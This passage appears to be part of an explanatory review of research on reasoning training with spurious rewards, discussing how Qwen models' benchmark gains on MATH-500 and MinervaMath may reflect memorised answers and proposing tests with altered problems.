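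Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much worse when the prompt used the standard chat format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement on MATH-500 from training only restored the accuracy it already had without that format.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside a Qwen model trained with such rewards. As training continued, the model assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the text as a whole, as they would expect if it were retrieving answers without following the problem. This didn't happen with Llama. The researchers traced the retrieval mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken it by changing the activity of particular neurons.

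Their method assumes part of the conclusion, because they counted a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Besides MATH-500, they mainly studied MinervaMath, where accuracy had also risen sharply. But Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could exactly complete only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each one. Qwen may have memorised the answers without the wording, or the gains on MinervaMath may have another cause.

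The contamination studies are compatible with Chu and colleagues' findings because the experiments differed. Chu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and then changed the rule, so an answer memorised under the old rule would usually fail. The contamination studies used misleading rewards and left the test questions unchanged, so a memorised answer would be correct. Neither design shows how reasoning training affects a model's answer to a famous riddle with one word changed. Researchers could test this by giving Qwen altered MATH problems before and after training with random rewards. If the training strengthens memorised answers, the model should give the original answers to the altered problems more often after training.

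With checkable rewards, a program marks the memorised answer wrong even when a human rater would overlook the changed word. This helps only if the training questions include altered versions, because on the original riddle reciting the answer earns the same reward as working it out. The answer key must also be right, and it often wasn't in the cases of answer thrashing.
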